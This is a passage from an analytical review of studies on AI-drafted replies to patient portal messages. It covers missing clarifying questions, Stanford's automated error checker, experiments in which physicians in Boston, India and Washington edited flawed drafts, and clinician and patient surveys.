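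### Questions the drafts did not ask

Among the replies that the NYU physicians marked down for information, they called 24 of 39 staff replies incomplete, compared with 11 of 33 drafts. But they probably noticed questions that went unanswered more readily than questions that should have been asked.

The drafts did poorly at asking questions in the Ohio State study. Of the 139 general drafts, 42 asked useful questions and 52 had a shortcoming in this area, which Lee and colleagues define as questions that were out of place or redundant, such as those about something other than the patient's main problem. The 52 are therefore mostly drafts with badly chosen questions, and the number that left out a needed question could be higher.

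One of the San Diego drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues published replied to a patient with elbow pain. It mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy and left the choice for an appointment. It contained no questions, such as how the pain started or whether the patient could move the arm.

The largest study of this problem is *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, from Dartmouth College and Dartmouth Health. The researchers collected about 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinicians' replies from primary care between 2020 and 2024. They used 144,000 pairs for training and 700 messages for testing. Three small models that a hospital could run itself, from the Llama and Qwen families, answered all 700. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS answered only 100 semi-synthetic messages, because the team kept real patient data away from outside companies. Connecticut Public's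 *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* reports that the researchers trained all six models on the conversations, but the paper describes training only for the small ones.

A classifier then labelled every sentence by theme, such as empathy, a question about symptoms or a treatment plan:

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians, all three test sets | Clinicians, replies really sent | Small models, plain prompt | Small models, prompt listing the themes |
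|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 5% | 2% | 26% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| A medical assessment, such as a likely cause | 34% | 38% | 89% | 94% |
| A treatment plan or instruction | 19% | 27% | 82% | 79% |

The models offered assessments and treatment far more often than clinicians did, regardless of which clinicians they are compared with. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, told Connecticut Public that models tend to go straight to diagnosing the cause of a pain, whereas a clinician would first ask when it started. The invented draft for the dizzy man follows the same pattern.

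The size of the gap in questions depends much more on which replies the drafts are compared with. In two of the three test sets, paid clinicians wrote the replies in a form with a separate box for each theme, and the researchers asked them what they would include if they had unlimited time. A primary care doctor working this way asked about symptoms in 79% of replies, and a team of nurses did so in 23%. The third set was 300 replies that clinicians had sent to patients, and only 5% of them asked about symptoms, though these clinicians may have phoned the patient or booked a visit instead. Since a busy clinician's own replies usually lack such questions too, she is unlikely to notice when a draft leaves them out.

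Other evidence suggests that questions are more common in practice. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that clinicians in its training data often needed to ask for details before deciding on a plan, and that models trained on those replies sometimes answered a patient with a series of questions. But after the small Dartmouth models were trained on 144,000 past conversations, only 2% of their replies asked about symptoms, even though the share with an assessment fell to 23%.

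The Dartmouth paper does not give these shares for Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS, but its scores allow a guess. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the clinician's themes the model included with how many of the model's themes the clinician used. All three models scored 0.50 on medical assessment with either prompt. Clinicians included an assessment in about a third of those replies, and a model that put one in every reply would score almost exactly 0.50, so these three larger models probably offered one nearly every time. Their average score for questions about symptoms, though, rose from 0.36 with a plain prompt to 0.79 with the list of themes, close to the 0.80 that clinicians reached when the team compared them with one another.

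A draft can differ from a clinician's reply without containing an error. When the team treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the overlap in content scored 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the best commercial model.

### Length and tone

The NYU physicians marked down 27 drafts and 40 staff replies for communication. They called 13 of the drafts too wordy and criticised the tone of three, while they criticised 18 of the staff replies for tone and seven for wordiness. The drafts averaged 91 words and the staff replies 65, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The drafts required about an eighth-grade reading level, and the staff replies a sixth- to seventh-grade level.

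A polite draft can be a poor reply to an upset patient. Hu and colleagues describe a study of 50 negative messages in which GPT-3.5's replies were about three times as long as the clinicians' and could make an emotional exchange worse. The doctors in *Editing with AI* found the model's answers too formal and changed even good ones to sound more natural.

These flaws matter less for medical decisions than a missed emergency does, but tone can also hide missing content. Some clinicians who graded Epic's drafts for Cao and colleagues said the drafts acknowledged and reassured the patient without answering the question. Cao's team, like the NYU researchers, suspects the cause is deliberate caution.

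### How the automatic checker works

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) describes software that a Stanford team built to look for errors in drafts, because physicians cannot read every draft twice. The team worked with 146,681 sets of messages from October 2024 to January 2025, each containing the patient's message, the draft and the reply the clinician sent.

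Physicians and researchers first wrote 37 error codes for the problems they expected. OpenAI's o3-mini model then labelled 1,000 of the sets and proposed a new code whenever no existing one fitted. A physician merged duplicates and reorganised the rest. The final list has 59 codes in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication and readability, accessibility, bias and stigma, and privacy and security.

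The software turns each patient's message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then searches past messages with the same physician, department and specialty and picks up to five that are closest to the new one, along with their replies. For the dizzy man, it might find five earlier patients who felt dizzy on blood pressure tablets, and some of the replies might ask about fainting. A physician who checked 56 of these searches found the results useful about 86% of the time.

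The check for errors has two stages. In the first, a language model reads the message, the draft, the available chart information and the past replies, then decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why. If it finds one, the second stage chooses the matching codes from the list and gives a confidence score and a reason for each.

The past replies help the checker judge what is normal in a particular clinic, but if clinicians there seldom ask dizzy patients about fainting, the examples give the model no reason to flag a draft that omits the question. Some of the past replies presumably began as AI drafts, since the archive dates from when the tool was in use.

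To test the checker, one physician labelled 100 drafts. The sample was meant to contain equal numbers of drafts with and without errors flagged by the software, so it does not show how common errors are. The checker and the physician gave exactly the same set of codes to 50 drafts, compared with 33 when the software worked without the past replies. Its mistakes were not evenly spread:

| Drafts with at least one error (of 100) | Physician | Checker |
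|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 57 | 36 |
| Clinical reasoning | 54 | 36 |
| Communication and readability | 16 | 32 |

The checker found 58% of the individual errors that the physician marked, and 44% of the errors it reported matched the physician's. It often called clear instructions ambiguous and missed advice that broke the clinic's own procedures, which are sometimes unwritten, as Chen and colleagues point out. The checker is therefore a rough tool, and weakest on the clinical errors that matter most. How well a second physician would have matched the first is unknown, but the NYU physicians' disagreements suggest that the match might not have been very close.

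### Errors in the drafts clinicians used

The Stanford team ran the checker on 1,570 more drafts. It found 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians used, or 0.27 per draft, and 989 errors in the 1,438 they did not use, or 0.69 per draft. The average over all 1,570 was 0.65.

Both the 0.27 and the 0.69 refer to the model's drafts. The team had the replies that patients received but did not run the checker on them, so the 0.27 error rate does not show how many of the 36 errors clinicians corrected before sending.

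The checker flagged 307 drafts, about one in five, and found more than three errors in each on average, so the overall average of 0.65 errors per draft doesn't mean that two in three drafts had one. If errors clustered the same way in the 132 drafts that were used, about 11 of those had errors.

The lower rate suggests that clinicians tended to pick the better drafts, which is some evidence that they read them before using them. But they may also have used drafts mostly for easy messages, as Columbia's clinicians probably did, and the model has fewer chances to make errors on those. Chen and colleagues did not compare used and unused drafts for messages of similar difficulty.

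The drafts clinicians used differed most from those they didn't use in flaws that are easy to see. Incomplete answers were 8 percentage points less common in the used drafts, a lack of empathy 4 points, and another patient's data or a wrong name in the greeting a little over 2 points each. A few subtler errors were more common in the used drafts. Failure to direct a patient to more urgent care was 1.1 points more common, and a lack of instructions on what to do if things got worse was 0.4 points more common.

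The team had expected this pattern, in which clinicians reject drafts with obvious flaws and overlook what is missing. But the increases that suggest clinicians overlook omissions each amount to only one or two errors. A single error is 0.8% of the 132 used drafts and 2.8% of the 36 errors in them.

### What newer models changed

The graded drafts span several generations of models:

| Study | Messages or drafts from | Model that wrote the drafts | Graded by |
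|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* | Autumn 2023 | GPT-4 | 16 physicians |
| Lee and colleagues | 2023–2024 | GPT-3.5 | 2 physicians |
| Chen and colleagues | Oct 2024–Jan 2025 | Epic's tool, model not named | Software, with 1 physician checking 100 drafts |
| *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* | 2020–2024 (messages) | Three small models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS | Software, against clinicians' replies |
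| Cao and colleagues | Early 2026 | Epic's tool (model not named), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 clinicians |

The Ohio State error counts are therefore the least useful guide to current drafts. Guo and colleagues note that GPT-4 consistently beat earlier models in direct comparisons. Hu and colleagues describe one such test, in which GPT-4 gave appropriate and complete answers to 75% of 20 complex questions about vascular disease and GPT-3.5 came second.

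The radiation oncology comparison best shows what has improved since GPT-4. The clinicians thought that about 70% of the replies from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's drafts. The gains were largest in completeness and empathy, and smaller in correctness. Epic's completeness scores fell by about a quarter of a point with each one-point rise in the difficulty of the message, while the other two systems' scores barely changed.

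Cao and colleagues could not separate the effect of the models from that of fuller chart access and looser prompts. One reply used information added to the chart after the patient had written, which no real draft could have done. However, leaving out that message and another suspect one barely changed the scores.

A rating of "no editing needed" is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the six clinicians agreed fairly well about whether a reply was empathetic (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less about whether it was correct (0.25). The Gemini system, which told a patient to fast before a PSA test, had the highest average rating for overall quality. The models named in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the gradings don't cover models released in 2026.

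## Experiments with physicians editing drafts

An error in a draft reaches the patient only if the clinician leaves it in. Researchers can't measure how often that happens in live pilots, but in an experiment they can have physicians answer the same messages with and without drafts, or give them drafts with known errors. Teams in Boston, India and the Washington area have run such experiments, though no patients were waiting for the replies.

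### Six oncologists in Boston

In 2023 six radiation oncologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital answered messages from invented cancer patients. They first wrote the replies themselves and later edited drafts by GPT-4. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, report the results briefly, and the team's preprint, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, gives more detail. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the work on Stanford's error checker.)

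An oncologist on the team wrote sample cases, GPT-4 produced 100 more like them, and the oncologist revised those. Each case combined a patient's message with a summary of the chart, including the diagnosis, treatments, medicines and last oncology visit.

In one sample case, a 55-year-old man two weeks into chemotherapy and radiotherapy for lung cancer writes that he has been unusually tired for a week and asks whether he should be concerned. The sample handwritten reply includes questions about other symptoms and which daily tasks are giving him trouble, followed by reassurance that tiredness is normal during this treatment. GPT-4's draft also describes tiredness as common, but instead of questions it has five tips on rest, exercise, diet and relaxation, and advice to report any changes.

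Each oncologist handled 26 messages in each stage. Fifty-six messages went to two oncologists each and the other 44 went to one, for a total of 156 replies per stage. In the editing stage, the oncologists had to turn each draft into a clinically acceptable reply, then fill in a short survey about it. They did not know who had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they thought a person had.

The replies the oncologists wrote themselves averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the edited drafts averaged 160. Editing therefore shortened the drafts by only about 5%, although the oncologists' own replies were about a fifth as long as the drafts.

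In 11 of the 156 survey responses (7.1%), the oncologist judged that the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one more, that it could cause death. Most of these drafts were wrong about how urgent the case was or failed to convey the urgency.

The 7.1% comes from a survey question about how bad the harm from an unedited draft would be if it occurred. A separate question asked how likely the draft was to cause harm, so the 7.1% can include drafts that the oncologist considered very unlikely to hurt anyone. The oncologists rated the likelihood of harm as low in 82% of responses.

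The oncologists made larger edits to drafts they considered harmful or unacceptable. This comparison, which the Wisconsin pilot lacked, is somewhat reassuring. But an oncologist who overlooked a problem would have rated the draft acceptable and edited it lightly, so the pattern covers only the problems that somebody noticed. Neither account gives how many dangerous drafts were still dangerous after editing.

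### Whose advice the edited replies contained

The team sorted the content of every reply into ten categories, such as education about the illness, self-care at home and a recommendation to come in the same day. GPT-4's drafts less often included a recommendation to come in, urgently or not, or an action the physician would take, such as ordering a test, than the handwritten replies did. They more often included long explanations, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse.

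The edited replies had much the same mix of content as the drafts, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.81), but they differed clearly from handwritten replies (p < 0.0001). The statistical test compared totals across all the messages, so it does not show that each reply kept the advice in its draft.

The preprint's results for individual categories are more mixed. Because 56 messages had replies from two oncologists, the team ran each comparison twice, once with each oncologist's replies. In both runs, the edited replies named an action by the physician less often than the handwritten ones did. They also recommended urgent visits less often, but that difference was significant in only one run (p = 0.018, versus 0.18 in the other). Neither run showed a significant difference for non-urgent visits.

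The phrases the oncologists most often added to the drafts included "to come in". They apparently noticed that too few drafts recommended a clinic visit and partly corrected this. An oncologist editing the draft for the dizzy man this way might add a visit this week but not order the blood test she would have ordered on her own.

### Agreement between physicians

To see whether drafts made physicians agree more, the Boston team used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

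kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two physicians each recommended an urgent visit in 10% of their replies, chosen at random, both would recommend one in 1% of cases and neither would in 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they agreed on 90% of messages, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

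Averaged over the categories, kappa was 0.10 for handwritten replies and 0.52 for edited ones. The rise was very uneven:

| Content of the reply | Kappa, handwritten | Kappa, edited from a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive education | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| Clarifying questions | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Contingency plan | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Self-care at home | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Simple education | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Instruction to contact a clinician | −0.02 | 0.42 |
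| Non-urgent visit | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Urgent visit | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Action by the physician | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Handing a task to a colleague | 0.00 | Not applicable |

Agreement rose most on extensive education, contingency plans and clarifying questions. It hardly changed in the three categories covering visits and the physician's own actions, where the average kappa was 0.22 for handwritten replies and 0.25 for edited ones. The drafts therefore made the oncologists' medical advice about what to do at home much more alike, but had little effect on whether they agreed about seeing the patient or ordering something.

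Measured agreement on urgent visits even fell, though this may be an effect of how kappa is calculated. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is higher when a recommendation is rare. If the two physicians in the example each recommended an urgent visit in only 4% of replies and agreed on 94% of messages, they would agree more often than before, but kappa would be 0.22, half its earlier value. The edited replies probably did recommend urgent visits less often, and with 56 messages, a few replies can change kappa considerably.

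### Anchoring or a better answer

Chen, Guevara and colleagues interpret the results as signs of automation bias and anchoring. They suspect that the oncologists adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

The oncologists may have kept the model's educational content because they valued it, as the hospital's parent organisation, Mass General Brigham, suggested. They rated 58% of the drafts acceptable without any changes. Between appointments, few people would type five tips for coping with tiredness, but they might be glad to send tips someone else had written.

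This probably explains most of the added education and self-care advice. It does less to explain why physicians proposed fewer actions of their own, since a 160-word reply has plenty of room for "I'll order a blood test". The oncologists may have considered the draft's plan of self-care and watching for changes a reasonable substitute for a test. If so, the draft still changed the plan. Nobody graded the final replies against a correct answer, so it is unclear whether patients would have been better or worse off.

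The instructions also differed between the stages. Oncologists replied as they normally would in the writing stage, but in the editing stage they made the draft clinically acceptable. Under the editing instructions, an oncologist who would normally order a test but accepts that waiting is also reasonable should leave a draft's advice to wait unchanged. The sample draft opened with a statement that the information provided was enough to answer the patient. This could have discouraged questions, but edited and handwritten replies did not differ significantly in how often they contained a question.

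Some of the difference may be stylistic. The team did not count hedged statements, so "you may need to be seen" was not coded as a recommendation to come in. Drafts full of "may" and "might" would therefore appear to contain fewer decisions than a blunt 34-word reply. But patients are presumably less likely to act on hedged advice, so the difference would still matter.

All the oncologists wrote replies first and edited drafts later, and this fixed order is a weakness. By the editing stage they could have been more tired or less interested, and therefore more willing to leave a draft alone. If they had already answered the same messages by hand, remembering those answers should have made the edited replies closer to their own views. The preprint's abstract describes the messages in the editing stage as new, which rules out that effect but means that the edited and handwritten replies to a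 message came from different oncologists. Other two-stage studies have the same problem. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases first without and then with a model's help, lists the lack of a washout period or a crossover among its limitations. Tiredness might explain a few missing urgent visits in Boston, but it is very unlikely to explain replies nearly five times as long.

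The invented cases may have changed the size of the difference between handwritten and edited replies, but they can't be its cause, because both stages used the same kind of case. GPT-4 wrote the first version of the cases as well as the drafts, and it may be better at answering tidy messages in its own style than real ones. The oncologists also had no relationship with these patients and could not phone them.

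The physicians' ratings of how sick the patients were could have settled part of the argument, but the preprint reports them inconsistently. In the table, the oncologists judged the patient to be having a severe medical event in 33% of cases when writing and 22% when editing. In the text, the share was 22% when writing and 34% when editing. If the table is right, the drafts may have made patients seem less ill, which would strongly support anchoring.

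A cleaner test would randomly assign physicians one of two drafts for the same message, one advising the dizzy man to wait for his appointment and the other telling him to come in today. If the advice in the final replies followed the draft, that would be hard to explain by better explanations or the order of the stages. In the Boston experiment, anchoring is a likely explanation for the physicians' own actions, which a fuller answer explains poorly, but only a possible explanation for the urgent visits.

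### Nine eye surgeons in India

*Editing with AI*, the study in which some doctors corrected the model's time frames, avoids the problem of fixed order. In June and July 2025, nine ophthalmologists at Sankara Eye Hospital in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to change its draft. Each doctor used all three methods in random order. Two other doctors then rated each answer without knowing how their colleague had produced it.

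| Result | Written from scratch | Draft edited by hand | Draft changed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time (seconds) | 52 | 28 | 46 |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

*Editing with AI* supports the view that doctors keep drafts because the drafts are good. Colleagues rated answers that began as drafts significantly higher on accuracy and completeness than answers written from scratch, and they rated half as many of the edited drafts as harmful.

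The doctors also caught clear mistakes in their own field. A surgeon corrected a draft that assured patients no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. Another draft advised six hours without food beforehand, which suits a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually have a local one and need only two hours.

The doctors were more lenient with advice that merely differed from their own. One draft allowed patients to wash their hair after a week. The surgeon reviewing it would have told them to wait two weeks, but left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". The doctors said they often did this, and one said of the model's answers, "It changes our mindset."

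The draft worked much like a default. The surgeon knew that their opinion differed from it but didn't think the difference was worth an edit. A blind rater would not notice, because one week is also an acceptable answer. Some of the doctors saw a benefit for the hospital, which would rather have all its surgeons give patients the same date for a check-up.

The doctors may have let such differences stand because editing a draft saved them no time. Editing by hand took 50 seconds on average, about as long as writing a reply from scratch. The time saving came entirely from the 110 drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each, going by the averages in the paper. Those drafts were around 60 words long, which takes 15 seconds to read at an ordinary speed.

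The doctors left 76% of the drafts unchanged, whereas the Wisconsin physicians, of the drafts they used, sent 1.4% without edits. The questions in the Indian study were general ones that a doctor could answer without opening a chart, and nobody was waiting for a personal reply. Portal messages are usually harder to answer from a draft, so doctors in a clinic would probably leave far fewer than 76% unchanged.

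### Four flawed drafts in Washington

Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory went straight to the errors that get past physicians. Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages and edit them as needed before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

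- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply about stomach viruses to the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not sufficiently address the problem, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). That count can include physicians who tried to fix the error. Only five flagged the diabetic emergency. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one of the 20 corrected all four.

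Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited the text and still left the error in. Someone measuring text overlap would have counted these physicians as having reviewed the draft properly.

The clot and diabetic emergency drafts treat something urgent as routine, which is the kind of mistake that would matter for the dizzy man. The MedStar physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. One might have expected physicians to miss such omissions more often, since Stanford's Chen and colleagues argue that a busy clinician can catch an omission only by going beyond the patient's question and working through a mental checklist. But the experiment used only four drafts, too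 few to detect a modest difference. The diabetes draft also gave a wrong explanation that an alert reader could have challenged, so it was not purely an omission.

Automated checks often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs in which a language model checks clinical notes against the visit transcript. When comparing a flawed note with a correct version, the checkers scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time if it had added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time if something was missing (guessing would get 50%). Having the model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note worked better, but the two versions of that method still found only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. The study tested visit notes rather than replies to patients, which have no transcript to check against.

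### What can be concluded without a comparison group

All 20 MedStar physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the same problems they would have missed without them. If 14 of 20 physicians replying from scratch would also have taken the child's illness for a stomach bug, the draft caused almost none of the misses, and the finding reflects the difficulty of diagnosing diabetes from a portal message. If only two would have made that mistake, the draft caused most of the misses.

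The comparison would probably come out differently for each error. A physician writing from scratch would be unlikely to make the same typo, but she might well give outdated vaccine advice if she hadn't read the new guidance. For the clot and the diabetic child, the unaided miss rate is unknown.

Other experiments suggest that it would be lower than two thirds. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions with and without AI predictions. When the predictions were inaccurate, the clinicians' decisions were significantly less accurate than those they made alone, and they overtreated and undertreated more patients. The radiologists who rated mammograms also did much worse when the suggestions were wrong. But a prediction or a category differs from a paragraph of text, so the effect may differ in size.

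The MedStar experiment would also have benefited from a comparison group reviewing drafts written by people. In the simulated visits of *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians reviewed messages to patients and did not always know of any problems in them. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit 55% of the messages by an AI system, 58.3% of those by other primary care physicians, and 45% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewers may therefore leave many messages unchanged regardless of who wrote them, and the errors missed in the MedStar experiment could be due to the limits of reviewing itself as much as to trust in AI.

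Hospitals describe the clinician's review as the safeguard that makes AI drafts acceptable. In this experiment, the physicians reviewing drafts let through about two thirds of serious errors. Without a comparison group, the experiment can't show how they would have done on their own, but it does measure how well their review caught errors.

The figure might not hold in a clinic. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have led the physicians to check less carefully. Dangerous drafts are probably much rarer than four in 18 in a real inbox, which would make it even harder to stay alert. On the other hand, physicians in a clinic know many of their patients and can open the chart. They can also click "start blank reply" and think about the patient first, which the MedStar physicians could not do in the child's case.

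### Seven in a thousand

It is tempting to combine these results with the use rates from the pilots to see how often a dangerous draft might reach a patient. At Stanford, clinicians began 14.5% of the replies for which a draft was available from that draft. At Groningen, 25% of all replies clearly reused the draft's text. The rest of the calculation uses the 7.1% from Boston and the two thirds from MedStar:

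| Out of 1,000 replies with a draft available | With Stanford's 14.5% | With Groningen's 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that use the draft | 145 | 250 |
| Of those, drafts that could cause severe harm | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| Of those, errors the clinician misses | 6.9 | 11.8 |

The result is about 7 per 1,000 replies, or about 12 with the higher use rate. Neither number estimates how many patients are harmed by AI drafts, and multiplying either by a hospital's message volume would give a meaningless figure.

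Multiplying the 7.1% by the two thirds assumes that physicians overlook two thirds of the dangers they have already pointed out. The 7.1% is the share of drafts that the Boston oncologists rated as dangerous. They had noticed the problems in those drafts, so they presumably fixed many of them. MedStar's two thirds is the share of errors that physicians failed to fix, often without noticing them.

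Boston's 7.1% is also a share of survey responses about invented cancer patients, many of whom had new symptoms. It reflects how severe the harm would be if it occurred. Real inboxes also contain refill requests and messages about holiday gifts, so the share of dangerous drafts should be lower. The rate is an especially poor estimate for Groningen, where the prompts told the model not to give medical advice. Models have also changed since 2023, though Cao and colleagues did not show that newer models' drafts are clinically safe.

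The calculation also assumes that clinicians pick drafts at random. Stanford's error checker found less than half as many errors per draft among those clinicians used as among all drafts. If dangerous errors followed the same pattern, the 7 per 1,000 would drop to about 3. They may not, though, because missed escalations to urgent care were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used. The calculation also leaves out clinicians who read the draft, absorb its advice and then start a blank reply.

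Finally, the calculation leaves out the errors that clinicians make without drafts. The answers that the Indian surgeons wrote without drafts received twice as many harmful ratings as the drafts they edited by hand. If portal replies were similar, a hospital could have 7 dangerous draft-based replies per 1,000 and still be safer than before. It could also be less safe, if drafts led clinicians to miss emergencies they would have caught by reading the message alone. To find out which, a hospital would have to compare the same kinds of messages with and without drafts and check what happened to the patients.

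## What clinicians and patients report

Clinicians at Stanford did not answer messages faster with AI drafts, but they reported that the work felt much less demanding. Patients tend to like AI-written replies, although most want a clinician to check them first.

### Stanford's survey before and after the pilot

Garcia and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to participating clinicians before and after the pilot, and offered a $20 gift card to those who completed the questionnaire. Four questions, adapted from a NASA workload questionnaire, produced a task load score from 0 to 100. Another four produced a work exhaustion score from 0 to 4. Lower scores are better on both.

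Average task load fell from 61.3 to 47.3, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. The drop in task load is large, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, and the drop in exhaustion is about half that. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long.

But everyone in the survey had access to drafts, so there is no way to see how the scores would have changed without them. The researchers warn that the novelty of the tool may have improved the answers, as may the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave or respond differently because they know someone is studying them. The results by role add to the doubt:

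| Stanford group | Answered both surveys | Drafts used per clinician in five weeks | Task load before | Task load after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians and advanced practice staff | 30 | 9.9 | 59.1 | 50.8 |
| Primary care nurses | 5 | 5.0 | 54.8 | 43.9 |
| Primary care pharmacists | 7 | 5.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice staff | 21 | 1.1 | 64.7 | 48.5 |
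| Gastroenterology nurses | 10 | 45.0 | 63.7 | 42.8 |

The gastroenterology physicians used about one draft each in five weeks, while the primary care physicians used about ten. Yet the gastroenterology physicians' task load fell by 16 points, twice as much as the primary care physicians'. The draft counts cover everyone in the group, so the 21 gastroenterology physicians who answered the survey may have used more than average. Even if they had used all of the group's drafts, that would be only about three each, which seems too few to make a job feel so much lighter. Reading drafts without using them might have helped a little, but something else, such as a quieter summer or optimism about the tool, probably caused much of the drop.

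Only 73 of the 162 clinicians (45%) completed both questionnaires. All the nurses and all but one of the pharmacists completed both, but only 52 of the 141 physicians and advanced practice staff did. Clinicians who disliked the drafts or never tried them may have been less likely to answer the second questionnaire. If the other 89 clinicians had felt no change, the average drop in task load across all 162 would have been about six points instead of 14. The clinicians who completed both questionnaires felt better at the end of the pilot than before it, but the survey is only weak evidence that the drafts were the reason.

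Other surveys also found that clinicians felt some relief without being sure they had saved time. Hu and colleagues report that 40 of the 69 clinicians in the pilot by Yan and colleagues answered a questionnaire. Of those, 72% believed the tool could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought it could reduce their inbox time.

### Who would recommend the drafts

Stanford and Colorado both asked clinicians how likely they were to recommend the tool, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then calculated a net promoter score, which is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less, so it runs from −100 to 100. The measure is harsh because a group where everyone answered 6 would score −100.

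| Group | Respondents | Net promoter score |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford primary care pharmacists | 7 | 71 |
| Colorado nurses | 12 | 58 |
| Stanford gastroenterology nurses | 10 | 50 |
| Stanford primary care physicians and advanced practice staff | 30 | 13 |
| Stanford gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice staff | 21 | −19 |
| Colorado medical assistants | 14 | −29 |
| Colorado physicians and advanced practice staff | 43 | −43 |
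| Stanford primary care nurses | 5 | −60 |

Nurses gave both very high and very low scores. The score of −60 comes from only five people, so one different answer could have changed it by 20 points or more. English and colleagues suspect that Colorado's physicians were so much less enthusiastic than its nurses because physicians get the harder messages.

Colorado's physicians and advanced practice staff were less negative about the drafts than the score of −43 suggests. Of the 43 who answered, 20 agreed that they could reply more quickly and 28 agreed that the tone was appropriate, but only five agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits.

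Nurses in Colorado were also the most trusting. Eight of the 12 agreed that the tool carried a minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of the 43 physicians and advanced practice staff and two of the 14 medical assistants. The nurses may have been right about the messages they received. But nine of the 12 agreed that drafts let them deal with more messages without forwarding them. That saves physicians work, but it also means that nurses now use drafts to answer questions a physician would once have looked at. If the dizzy man's message is one of these, the draft has changed who makes the decision, even if the nurse edits it heavily.

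### Why clinicians used or ignored a draft

Stanford's team sorted the written comments from its second survey into themes and counted 143 remarks, 77 positive and 57 negative. Clinicians mainly valued having something to start from. One wrote that the drafts saved a lot of time "starting from scratch", and another that they helped with "the 'translation' cognitive work that I hadn't ever realized I was doing", meaning putting medical understanding into words a patient can follow. A clinician who has trouble with phrasing could use a draft this way without relying on it for medical judgement.

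Clinicians made eight positive remarks about the drafts' relevance and nine negative ones. One was pleased that a draft to a patient with frequent urinary infections included the last three urine test results. Another complained that the drafts often didn't match the question and were "sometimes way off".

Physicians in San Diego gave similar reasons, according to Hu and colleagues. Some found the drafts helpful as a first version or for adding empathy, while others found them too nice in tone and too focused on visits. The Boston experiment had the opposite problem with visits, as GPT-4's drafts recommended them less often than the oncologists did. The teams used different prompts and kinds of message, which may explain the contrast. It suggests that a hospital could unintentionally push its drafts towards or away from appointments.

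At Stanford, 37 remarks were about tone or length and only 14 were about accuracy or completeness. The drafts may have been mostly accurate, but flaws of style are also easier to notice. None of the themes was about whether a draft had changed the advice a clinician gave, and neither hospital asked about this in its survey. Clinicians might not have been able to answer anyway. If the clinician replying to the dizzy man accepts the draft's view that he can wait, she will probably remember it as her own.

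### What patients prefer

The largest experiment on patients' reactions took place at Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues sent surveys to 2,511 members of a volunteer advisory committee, nearly all of them current or former patients, and 1,455 responded (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025).

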